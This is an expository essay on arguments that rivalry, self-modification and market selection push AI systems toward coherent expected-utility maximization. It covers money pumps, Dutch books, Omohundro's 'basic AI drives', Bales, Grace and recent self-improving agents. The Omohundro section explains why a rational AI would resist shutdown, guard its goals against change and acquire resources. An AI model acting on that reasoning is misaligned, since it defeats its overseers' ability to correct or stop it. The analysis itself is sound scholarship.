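# Competition, arbitrage and selection as forces driving AI systems toward coherence

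## What coherence is and how an incoherent agent can lose

In decision theory, an agent is coherent if one scale of value and one set of probabilities can account for all of its choices. An incoherent agent will, in some circumstances, accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards whatever happens. Since the late 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that advanced AI systems will come under pressure to avoid such losses. The pressure could come from rivals, markets, developers or the systems' own efforts at self-improvement. These writers predict that the systems which remain will act like the rational agents of economics textbooks. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that competently pursue outcomes people do not want, so it matters whether this pressure exists and how strong it is.

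### Expected utility

A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected monetary value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility theory keeps this sum and changes what goes into it. Utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, take the place of pounds, because money is rarely all that an agent cares about. Credences, the agent's degrees of belief, take the place of objective chances, which the agent usually does not know. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes the expected utility of an act *a* as

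EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ), summed over every state *s* in S

Here S is the set of ways the world might be, Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in state *s*, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. An expected-utility maximizer picks the act with the largest sum.

A coherent agent need not calculate expected utilities. An explicit maximizer contains a utility function and a set of credences, and it chooses by calculating from them. An as-if maximizer makes choices that an observer could have predicted from such a calculation, however it actually makes them. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI, gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, he will spend as though he had put a price on a life. Suppose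 he funds every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and refuses every option above $600,000, with none in between. Any price between those figures fits his behaviour, though he may have no price in mind and may find the idea repugnant. Bales needs only the as-if claim, since he wants to predict what AI systems will do. Anyone hoping to open up a system and find its utility function needs the explicit claim.

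### The four axioms

Economists usually start with preferences and derive utility from them. The preferences are over prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For example, leaving the umbrella at home might be a prospect with a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. Expected utility theory places four conditions on preferences among prospects.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects. It prefers one of them, or it is indifferent.
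- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and otherwise C to a gamble that gives B with probability *p* and otherwise C. The shared chance of C makes no difference.

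John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the classic representation theorem connecting these conditions to the formula. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, the theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the four axioms behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The scale of that function is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding a million to each leaves every choice the same.

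The theorem does not involve trade, money or loss. Using it to make a prediction about AI requires showing that an agent loses something by violating an axiom.

### Losing through inconsistent preferences

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 unit of money for the swap. It starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging 1 unit each time, and the agent accepts all three offers. It now holds A again but is 3 units poorer. Because its preferences have not changed, the trader can repeat this cycle, known as a money pump, and take another 3 units each time.

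Cycles like this can have sensible origins. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and likes three better. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

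An agent that knows what is coming can escape the simplest pump. Suppose it knows all three offers in advance and would have to pay only at the last one. It can see that if it ends up holding B, it will pay to return to A. It prefers C to A less the payment, so it trades A for C and stops there without paying. Gustafsson restores the pump by asking for the money first. The agent, holding A, can pay a small fee to keep A and end the offers. If it refuses, the trader offers B, and if it refuses that too, the trader offers C. The agent knows it would take C over A at the last offer, so it would take B at the offer before, since it prefers B to C. Its first choice is therefore between B and A less the fee. It prefers A less the fee, so it pays, even though it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

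An agent that could bind itself to refuse all three offers would be safe. Gustafsson rejects this escape, arguing that it is irrational to act against one's own preference at the moment of choice. That may well be right about rationality, but the prediction about AI depends on how machines will actually behave, and an engineer might build one that sticks to its plans.

Violating independence can also cost money. Arbital adapts an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais, in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing, and if it lands tails, the player faces the original choice. Suppose a switch determines which option the player gets, and it starts at the $1 million option.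 Before the toss, a person with these preferences pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back. They lose one penny on heads or two on tails, when they could have left the switch alone and paid nothing.

Completeness is harder to defend this way. An agent might prefer A to a slightly worse version of A, yet be unable to compare either with a quite different option, B. It could then swap A for B, and B for the worse version of A. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps, and it can protect itself with a rule against taking anything worse than an option it has already given up. Bales notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that there is any exploitability argument for completeness when the question is how AI will behave. Bales suspects that one succeeds, but leaves the matter open. This matters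 because a single utility function can't represent an agent with incomplete preferences.

### Losing through inconsistent beliefs

Beliefs can go wrong in a similar way. An agent buys one ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and another for 0.60 that pays 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent spends 1.20, gets back 1 and loses 0.20 for certain. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

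Less obvious inconsistencies can be exploited in the same way. In Arbital's example, an agent puts prices on three tickets. The first pays $1 if Q happens, and its price is $0.60. The second pays $1 if Q and R both happen, is refunded if Q doesn't happen, and is priced at $0.70. The third also pays $1 if Q and R both happen, but with no refund, and is priced at $0.20, although the first two prices imply 0.60 × 0.70 = $0.42. An opponent sells the agent ten each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third. The opponent makes $4 if Q doesn't happen and $1 if it does, whether or not R happens.

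The statistician Bruno de Finetti gave the general result in 1937, and *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) states it as follows. Suppose exactly one of a finite list of states of the world will occur. A gamble assigns a payoff to each state, and it is acceptable to an agent if she is willing to take it at any small stake an opponent picks. Assume also that if she accepts each of two gambles, she accepts them together. Then no combination of acceptable gambles makes her lose in every state if and only if some probability distribution gives every acceptable gamble an expected value of zero or more.

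The first rain ticket, for example, is a gamble that gains 0.40 if it rains and loses 0.60 if it stays dry, so its expected value is zero or more only if the probability of rain is at least 0.60. The ticket on dry weather has the opposite payoffs, so the probability of rain must be at most 0.40. No probability meets both conditions, and the two gambles together lose 0.20 whether or not it rains.

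An agent can satisfy the theorem with different prices for buying and selling. Someone who buys the rain ticket at 0.30 or below and sells at 0.50 or above is coherent in Nau and McCardle's sense, even though no single probability of rain describes her. The distribution also doesn't have to match what she believes. Nau and McCardle interpret it as her probabilities multiplied by the value to her of an extra unit of money in each state, then rescaled to sum to 1. A farmer whom a drought would ruin may pay much more than the expected payout for a ticket that pays out in a drought, and no one can make a Dutch book against her for it. The stakes must be small because a large purchase might change what else she is willing to buy.

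Recent work on language models treats this kind of incoherence as a matter of degree. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses a known equivalence between the largest sure loss per unit staked and the distance from an agent's prices to the nearest coherent ones. For the rain tickets, the nearest coherent prices are 0.50 and 0.50, each 0.10 away, and the sure loss per unit staked is also 0.10. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers bets spread over time against a predictor whose current forecast differs from the one it expects to hold after updating. If D is the total variation distance between the two forecasts (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event), an opponent whose bets respect a limit on liability can extract at most D/(1 + D) of the predictor's wealth as a sure loss. For a gap of 0.10, that limit is about 9%. The limit depends only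 on how far apart the two forecasts are, so either could still be accurate. Perfectly coherent beliefs can also be badly wrong, and an agent that bets on them will lose money to anyone who knows better.

### From exploitability to a prediction about AI

Stephen Omohundro's 2007 and 2008 papers on self-improving AI first used these losses to forecast how machines would behave. Bales states the argument most carefully, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive work. His version has three premises. *Exploitability* is the premise that an agent who violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. *Avoidance* is the premise that AGI will not accept such trades. Together with a representation theorem, these two premises imply that AGI will behave as if maximizing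 expected utility. *Informativeness* is the premise that knowing this would help people predict what AGI will do. Bales rejects all three premises but accepts weaker versions of them.

Bales finds no argument in the literature that agents who violate continuity are exploitable. Gustafsson's example of a violation is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. They will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of death, and the same for a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end. They get something for each penny, so there is no guaranteed loss, though a fixed price for a vanishing benefit looks odd. Gustafsson accepts that this is not quite a money pump but still thinks it counts against the preferences. Bales doubts that we can learn much about AI from it. A system designed to promote wellbeing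 might give infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people, and would then accept some finite loss to reduce any chance of it. Nor would such a system be easy to exploit, since a stranger who promised it infinite value for £100 would have to persuade it that the promise was honest and that the £100 had no better use.

One could repair the argument by dropping continuity and using a looser mathematical model, but that model might rule out very little. One could also keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, which Bales thinks is reasonable as long as people remember that it is a simplification.

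The argument that AGI will avoid being openly exploitable starts from the great deal of effort that will go into making it competent. Developers will work on this directly, more capable systems will attract money and further work while others drop out, and AI will itself help to improve AI. If open exploitability gets in the way of competence, these pressures should tend to remove it. Bales accepts this but doubts that they will remove it completely, partly because he thinks the drawbacks of full immunity would outweigh its benefits. He points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, even in fiercely competitive markets. With three directors and three options, majorities can easily prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even though each director's own ranking is consistent. Boards still vote this way, which suggests that either few people find ways to profit from the cycles or voting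 has advantages that outweigh the losses. Bales concludes, more modestly, that optimization will push AGI closer to expected-utility maximization than it would otherwise have been, especially in situations that it meets often or where exploitation is a real danger.

### Whether coherence rules anything out

A more basic difficulty for informativeness is that an agent with apparently cyclic preferences can count as maximizing expected utility if outcomes are described finely enough. Suppose an agent swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. It may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and thought each swap worth a penny. Its preferences are then not cyclic if the description of each outcome includes the time.

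Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this into a general objection in 2018. Whatever an agent does, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to doing exactly that in those circumstances and 0 to everything else. Even a robot that just twitches on the floor maximizes a function of this kind. So if all we know about a system is that it maximizes the expectation of some utility function, we cannot conclude that it is dangerous, or even that it is goal-directed, in the sense of acting across varied situations to bring about certain outcomes. Shah accepts that people may well build goal-directed AI, but he argues that the theorems do not show that they will.

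Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees with Shah about what is logically possible but disputes the lesson many readers took from him. An observer may be able to invent a utility function that makes an agent's behaviour look coherent, but the agent's own preferences may still conflict. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for agreeing that the user will come only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for roughly what it had at $5. An agent could want exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the program actually wants its user to have a membership, wants a better membership and wants to save money, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has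 a reason to change.

Grace also compares two parked cars, one with a couple happily sitting and talking, and the other with a couple who cannot agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Only the first car is likely to still be there in the evening.

The reply assumes that the system has internal preferences distinct from the behaviour they produce. Grace defends this idea but admits that it is unclear when an internal mechanism counts as a preference, and an agent without preferences of this kind would face no such pressure. Where the pressure does operate, she guesses that it favours goal-directedness. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start valuing some complicated sequence of trades, and once it has settled, it will waste less and get more of what it already wanted. This is a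 conjecture about how agents usually resolve conflicts among their preferences, and no theorem supports it. Grace is also cautious about how strong the pressure is, since after hundreds of thousands of years humans still make the inconsistent choices that Allais described.

### How the pressure could reach an AI system

An incentive changes an agent only if something responds to it, and Grace identifies three ways in which that could happen.

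The agent may make itself coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page whose main author is Grace, lists what this would take. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in a logical relation among many preferences. The likely loss has to be large enough to deserve its attention. The agent has to see the loss as a reason to become coherent, rather than conclude that a series of individually good trades must be good overall. It also has to be able to change its own preferences.

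An agent's developers, rather than the agent itself, may make it more coherent, either by designing it to be more consistent or by keeping whichever versions succeed. They can correct an inconsistency that the agent cannot notice. Their motive may have little to do with coherence itself. A developer who will not pay $13 for a red ball has good reason to fix an assistant that pays $15 for one on Tuesdays, even if the assistant's preferences about Tuesdays are perfectly consistent.

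The agent may instead stay as it is and lose ground to consistent rivals. Grace worked out her argument for agents that reform themselves. She expected their makers and competition to have similar effects but didn't examine either in detail. Competition, at least, differs in an important way because it can make incoherent agents rarer without making any of them more coherent.

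## Self-modifying agents that remove their own inconsistencies

The idea that an AI system might make itself coherent goes back to Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that could understand and rewrite itself. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he predicted that self-improving systems would converge on one architecture, the rational agent that John von Neumann had described for economics. He expected this whether a system began as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover.

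### From wasted resources to rational choice

The argument is easiest to follow in Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, from September 2007. Anything a system does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and having more of these resources helps with almost any goal. Omohundro calls something a vulnerability if it uses up resources without benefiting the system by the system's own standards.

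Omohundro's main example is a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. The driver goes from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back to Palo Alto, spending time and fuel to end up at the starting point. Unlike a money pump, this loop doesn't require a trader. He also counts openness to a Dutch book as a vulnerability.

Omohundro next supposes that the system can inspect and change its own program. If it finds a loop like the driver's, it has a reason to remove the loop, because the repair uses resources once and the savings last as long as the system runs. It has the same reason to remove each remaining vulnerability. When none is left, he says, the expected utility theorem applies and the system must behave as a rational economic agent.

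He argued from losses because nobody can assume that a system with a complicated history will obey a list of axioms. But his last step, from having no vulnerabilities to being fully rational, is weaker than he supposed because of the gaps Bales notes concerning continuity and completeness.

Omohundro also describes a male bird that attacked its reflection in the shiny bumper of his car for hours, and came back every day for a month. He calls this a vulnerability in the bird's preferences, but those preferences may have been consistent. The bird wanted to drive rivals out of its territory and wrongly believed that there was one in the bumper. An expected-utility maximizer with the same unshakeable belief would have done the same thing. So a system can waste a great deal without being incoherent, and if it tries to reduce waste, its mistakes about the world may matter more than its inconsistencies.

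### Why the system has to look ahead

Omohundro uses the bird mainly to contrast evolution with self-improvement. If the species had evolved among cars with shiny bumpers, males that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring than males that fought them. Evolution corrects the flaws exposed by situations that arise and can leave any number of others in place. He thinks this explains why people behave irrationally mostly in situations that were rare in their evolutionary past.

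In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) observes that economic rivals also can only put pressure on behaviour that somebody is already exploiting. He argues that a self-improving system would differ because it would look for every weakness that could ever cause it a loss.

The argument needs this foresight to reach its conclusion, because the theorem concerns all of an agent's preferences, including those about choices it will never face. Suppose the driver notices the fuel gauge falling and adopts a rule against visiting any city twice in one day. The driving stops, but the driver's preferences about cities are still circular, and the rule doesn't change the driver's preferences among jobs or roulette bets. A system made of many such patches might rarely lose anything in familiar circumstances, but an observer could infer little from that about how it would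 behave in new ones.

No system could find all its inconsistencies by checking its preferences one by one, because even three outcomes can be combined into infinitely many gambles. It would have to examine the rule that produces its choices. The surest way to remove the inconsistencies would be to replace that rule with one that calculates each choice from a single utility function and a single set of probabilities.

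Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) predicts that systems will represent their goals as economic utility functions. In the 2008 talk, he says that designers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm. But a system that can reason about the future will see that its later versions will also modify themselves, and it will want its present goals stated clearly enough for those versions to serve them. His prediction of explicit maximizers is stronger than the as-if claim that Bales examines.

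### What follows once a system is rational

Omohundro derives four tendencies, which he calls drives, from rational choice and the usefulness of resources. They are efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition, and creativity, meaning the search for new ways to produce utility. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It would improve its search algorithms and try to get more computing power. It would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off. It would also guard its utility function, since a version that liked checkers as well would play less chess. An opposing goal can override a drive, but the system would then achieve its other goals less well.

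He allows a few exceptions to the rule about guarding the utility function. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, a system might deliberately give itself a preference for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, and then reveal this to its opponents to deter them.

These drives depend less on coherence than the order of the argument suggests. Omohundro later wrote that they apply almost as strongly to systems of limited rationality, and gave the example of insects that expertly avoid predators through fixed responses. A machine with a few circular preferences could resist being switched off just as well as a perfectly consistent one. So AI systems could have these drives even if they never become fully coherent.

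### Whether the repair is worth its price

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examine Omohundro's argument in a study of famous predictions about AI. They separate the claim that an AI *could* come to have these drives from the claim that it very likely *would*. They think he makes a strong case for the first claim, because each change would help the AI towards its goal. They argue that the second claim needs further assumptions.

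The argument that agents will remove their own inconsistencies assumes, among other things, that the resulting losses are large enough to matter. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they seldom lose money to the same trick repeatedly. An AI that was equally good at looking after itself would lose only small amounts. An expected-utility maximizer would object to any loss it could avoid without giving anything up, but the system deciding whether to repair itself is not yet a maximizer and may tolerate small losses.

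Omohundro recognized that repairs also use resources. In the 2008 talk, he says that a system will want to eliminate all its irrationalities if doing so does not use too many. His *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) explains that a system would not think forever about how to think, because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than further thought. The same reasoning applies to the search for vulnerabilities. If an inconsistency would lose the system 3 units, and there is a 1% chance that the situation will ever come up, then removing it is worth 0.03 units. A rational system would leave it alone if finding and fixing it used more than that.

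Bales adds that an AI could put this effort into something else. Investors who understand the stock market better than the AI can take its money however consistent its preferences are, so it might do better to study finance. Exact maximization over detailed descriptions of the world is also beyond any realistic computer. These limits make self-improvement more like evolution. A system with limited resources would concentrate on the situations it considers likely and damaging, and leave many others unexamined. It could still fix some problems before they caused any loss, which evolution cannot do.

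Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh also argue that reform could be dangerous by the system's own standards. A maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. Suppose an assistant cares about its user's time, privacy and friendships but has no settled view of how to trade them off. If it writes itself a utility function that omits friendships, it will then give them up whenever that saves a minute. A system that understands itself poorly may be unable to tell beforehand what it will lose, and later rounds of self-improvement could make the loss permanent, so it has good reason to hold back from reforming itself.

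Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, makes a related argument about improvements in general. He imagines an AI whose objective credits it only for the paper clips it makes itself. It copies this objective into a more capable system, which is then credited only for its own paper clips and has every reason to take the first AI's resources. Salib expects AIs of roughly human ability to recognize this danger before they know how to prevent it, and so to put off improving themselves. He admits that an arms race could push them into it anyway, though he thinks AIs could cooperate to avoid one more easily than people can. Adjusting a single preference would be much less risky than building a more capable successor, but the repair Omohundro predicts, in which a system rewrites its goals as a utility function, is a large change.

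Omohundro calls self-modification a sensitive action because a subtle change of goals could make a system behave badly, by its current standards, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expects systems to study themselves closely before they change anything. In his account, rational agents protect their utility functions because they care about their current goals. The same concern would give an inconsistent agent a reason to protect its current preferences.

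The critics' other evidence is that people don't often try to become more rational and sometimes avoid it on purpose. This evidence is weaker because people cannot rewrite their own brains, and someone who gives up a little rationality for pleasure may be treating rationality as a means to other things.

### Which preference to give up

Suppose an AI system manages a delivery van and has the driver's circular preferences about where to park it. The system is designing its successor, and to make the successor consistent, it has to drop at least one of its three preferences. If it drops the preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley, the successor will rank Berkeley first, San Francisco second and Palo Alto last. When the van is in Palo Alto, the successor will spend fuel to take it to Berkeley. By the present system's preferences, this is worse than just wasting the fuel, because it prefers Palo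 Alto to Berkeley.

Bales uses a case with this structure to show that building a consistent successor can leave the system that builds it worse off. The argument assumes that the system has preferences about where the van ends up, no matter which system controls it. A system with preferences only about the trips it ordered itself would be indifferent to what its successor did.

The other two repairs are no better. If the system drops its preference for Berkeley over San Francisco, its successor will favour San Francisco. If it drops its preference for San Francisco over Palo Alto, its successor will favour Palo Alto. If the system judges each repair by where the van would end up, it prefers the repair that leads to Berkeley over the one that leads to San Francisco, the one that leads to San Francisco over the one that leads to Palo Alto, and the one that leads to Palo Alto over the one that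 leads to Berkeley. These preferences are circular too, so it can't use them to choose a repair. It could design a successor that was indifferent between the three cities and never spent fuel on moving the van, but that successor would also pass up every trip that the present system thinks worthwhile.

Reform could still make sense if the van has been going round in circles for weeks, because the system may well prefer one unwanted trip to an endless series of them. But this holds only if the system is already losing a lot or expects to. If the loop is only a theoretical possibility, the successor's unwanted trips may be the greater loss.

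The problem is also milder when the inconsistency is closer to noise. Grace's creature, whose price for a red ball wavers, gives up very little by settling on one rate, whereas the van's manager has three firm preferences and has to overrule one of them. Bales thinks it is unclear whether advanced AI will modify itself to avoid exploitation.

### Rationality within a budget

Omohundro's later work gave more weight to limits on computing power. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argued that any irrationality in a system is an opportunity for self-improvement. A sufficiently powerful system should therefore come close to the best behaviour possible with its resources, and should become more rational as it gains more of them.

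He made this precise with what he called rationally shaped systems. A fully rational shaper has a utility function and a set of probabilities, and uses them to choose from a class of machines with limited computing power. Each machine has one rule for how its internal state changes when it observes something and another for which action it takes in each state. The shaper picks the machine whose actions have the highest expected utility.

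With almost no computing power, the best machine may take the same action every time. For example, if one end of a line has a reward and the other a punishment, a machine that always moves toward the reward does as well as possible. With a little more power, the best machine responds directly to what it senses. With more still, it can learn from experience which of two levers gives the better reward, and machines with even more power can model the world and reason about their own reasoning. The returns usually diminish, so the shaper should stop adding computing power when another unit uses as many resources as it brings in. Omohundro uses this to explain why small-brained insects survive alongside mammals.

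This answers the objection that full rationality requires more resources than a real machine has, but it also weakens the prediction. The machine that always moves left is optimal on its line, but we can't infer from this what it would do anywhere else. A limited machine can be the best available and still choose inconsistently in situations that its shaper thought too unlikely to plan for.

The definition also assumes that the shaper has consistent preferences. When a system shapes itself, the shaper has the system's flaws. Earlier work had proved that being able to self-modify does not harm a perfectly rational agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this fails for an agent that sometimes picks the wrong action, has slightly wrong values, has an inaccurate model of its environment or discounts the future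 at the wrong rate. Self-modification can make such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially, and can gradually turn an agent that shared human values into one that does not. An imperfect agent may make a bad change, and the changed agent then decides what to change next. So an agent may need to be fairly rational before it can safely make itself more rational.

### What today's self-modifying systems edit

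AI systems that modify themselves now exist. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) divides them into two groups. Some update the weights of the underlying model, using examples the model has generated, its assessments of its own output, or its experience of attempting tasks. Others edit the prompts, stored memories, tools and control code around the model.

The theoretical ideal behind much of this work is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It rewrites its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, whenever it can prove that the change would raise its expected utility. It has all the foresight that Omohundro's argument requires, but it starts with a utility function, so it does not show how an incoherent system would acquire one.

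Recent systems use tests instead of proofs. The agents in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) are coding programs that modify their own code to get better at coding. An archive stores the variants, and new agents descend from old ones. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the language models inside these agents stay frozen and that benchmark results replace proof. The same paper describes Dream-RSI, a 2026 system that changes its policy for exploring new ideas but not its underlying coding agent. It improves the policy in simulations built from its past discoveries.

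In this respect, the new systems resemble evolution more than the far-sighted agent Omohundro described. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), each edit in earlier systems responded to one agent's attempt at one task, typically a recent failure. The paper's method compares results across several tasks and lines of descent, which gives the agent better evidence about what to change. That evidence still comes from tasks that agents have attempted, so it gives these systems no reason to remove an inconsistency that never lowers a score.

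In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) ran what seems to be the closest thing so far to a test of whether agents revise their own preferences. They gave coding agents short statements of values and had them improve a program over 15 sessions. One statement favoured openness, with an instruction to prefer bold changes to small safe ones, and another favoured conservation, with an instruction to reuse proven approaches. In the main experiments they restored the original statement before every session, but in a follow-up on a programming-contest problem they let the agents edit their values and carry the changes forward.

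The agents did edit their statements, and the gap between the best and worst average scores across the six groups, including two controls, shrank to about a third of its former size. The openness agents' average fell from about 572,000 to 557,000, while the conservation agents' average rose from about 512,000 to 537,000. On a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

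Liang and colleagues did not measure whether the new statements were more consistent than the old ones. Agents that start with opposite values can end up performing more alike without any of them resolving a conflict among its own preferences, and a longer list of instructions can contain more conflicts. The statements were only text that the agents read at the start of each session, so changing them did not alter the underlying model or any preferences it had acquired in training. A more direct test would give an agent instructions that conflict only in situations its task never produces, and check whether the agent removes the conflict anyway.

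## Whether markets favour rational traders and firms

An agent that never fixes its own inconsistencies may still lose to rivals that have fewer. Economists studied this idea long before writers on AI did, because they wanted to know why theories that assume perfectly rational people should describe markets made up of ordinary people. One answer, called the market selection hypothesis, is that markets shift wealth to agents who act rationally on accurate beliefs and drive out the rest.

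### From surviving to maximizing

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, wanted to do economics without assuming that firms maximize profits. Under uncertainty, each choice leads to a range of possible profits, and nobody can know in advance which choice will earn the most. A firm stays in business if it makes a profit, and to do that it only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if they all perform poorly.

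He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be. The same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose wages rise and no firm changes the size of its workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average firm will come to use less labour, as if firms had responded sensibly to the higher wages.

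Alchian also warned against treating long survival as evidence of skill. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won equally many tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing.

Stephen Enke (1951) and Milton Friedman (1953) went further, arguing that selection justifies treating firms as if they were maximizers. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes Enke's view that, under active competition, only firms that have almost or completely optimized their position survive in the long run, whether through luck or skill. Economists could then predict an industry's behaviour by treating all its firms as experts at maximizing long-run earnings. Friedman argued that a business prospers and expands when its behaviour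 happens to match rational maximization, and otherwise shrinks unless somebody keeps putting money in. He compared businesses to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he could solve the equations for each shot.

Enke's claim requires stronger assumptions than Alchian's. Competition can only select among existing firms, so if none of them maximizes profit, the survivors will just be the best of those that exist. Alchian thought that firms mostly copy whatever has worked for others, and he doubted that trial and error would lead them to maximum profit. A firm that improves by small steps can get stuck where every small change makes it worse off, even if a larger change would make it better off. If conditions keep changing, the firm cannot tell whether its last step was an improvement.

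Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that economists who believe in selection should model it instead of assuming the result they expect, as Blume and Easley recount. When economists eventually built such models, the results were mixed.

### Orderly markets without rational traders

Other economists asked how rational individuals must be for a market to look rational from outside. Gary Becker's 1962 paper, which Peck calls a classic in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (2006), showed that a consumer who chooses at random from everything they can afford will on average buy less of a good when its price rises. Suppose someone spends £12 on onions and bread and divides it at random. On average they spend £6 on onions, which buys six bags at £1 each but only three at £2. The limited budget alone makes demand fall as textbooks predict.

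Becker meant this as a defence of ordinary economics, since its predictions would hold even if people were irrational. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) argues instead that if the predictions are the same whether or not people maximize, their success gives no reason to believe that people do.

Israel Kirzner replied at the time that Becker had not eliminated rationality, as Langlois (2009) recalls in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*. Becker's consumers take prices as given, so someone else must set them.

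In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) had random programs set the prices too. The project grew out of a Carnegie Mellon course where students first traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) says that the students challenged him to enter his own program, and that he and Gode wrote one with a single line of code. Six sellers each asked a random price between their cost and $200, and six buyers each bid a random price between zero and the value of the good to them. The only restriction was that nobody could propose a trade at a loss to themselves.

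Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86. The students' prices soon settled in the low eighties. The random programs' prices varied more but also came close to the prediction, and the programs captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade, practically the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this result. The ban on losses seems to account for much of the order in prices, since programs allowed to trade at a loss produced a very different pattern.

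The 99% figure does not hold for every market. Sunder reports that efficiency in a simplified model can fall to about 80% when there is an endless supply of high-cost sellers and low-value buyers to displace better trades. A replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that the original result also depends on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules.

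Even so, the experiment shows that an orderly market is weaker evidence of coherent traders than it might seem. A random seller whose unit costs $34 may ask $150 for it and a moment later ask $60. Apart from refusing to sell at a loss, the seller follows no preferences, yet a market of such traders does nearly as well as one made up of business students.

### Profit-maximizing firms that fail

A model of selection among firms needs some way for poor results to drive a firm out. Sidney Winter, and later Winter and Richard Nelson, assumed that firms grow by reinvesting their profits. If two firms start with equal capital and earn 10% and 8% a year on it, the more profitable firm will have 71% of their combined capital after 50 years and more than 97% after 200. Blume and Easley point out that Nelson and Winter hold prices fixed and give every firm the same technology, so one way of running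 a firm is always the most profitable. Under those conditions profit maximizers take over, though slowly if their advantage is small.

When profits are uncertain, as they are in practice, this result can reverse. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied firms that maximize the expected sum of their dividends, with later dividends counting for less. They proved that such a firm is sure to fail in finite time. Its best policy is to pay out any cash above a certain level, because beyond that point its owners would rather have the money now. With its reserves capped, the firm will eventually have a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it.

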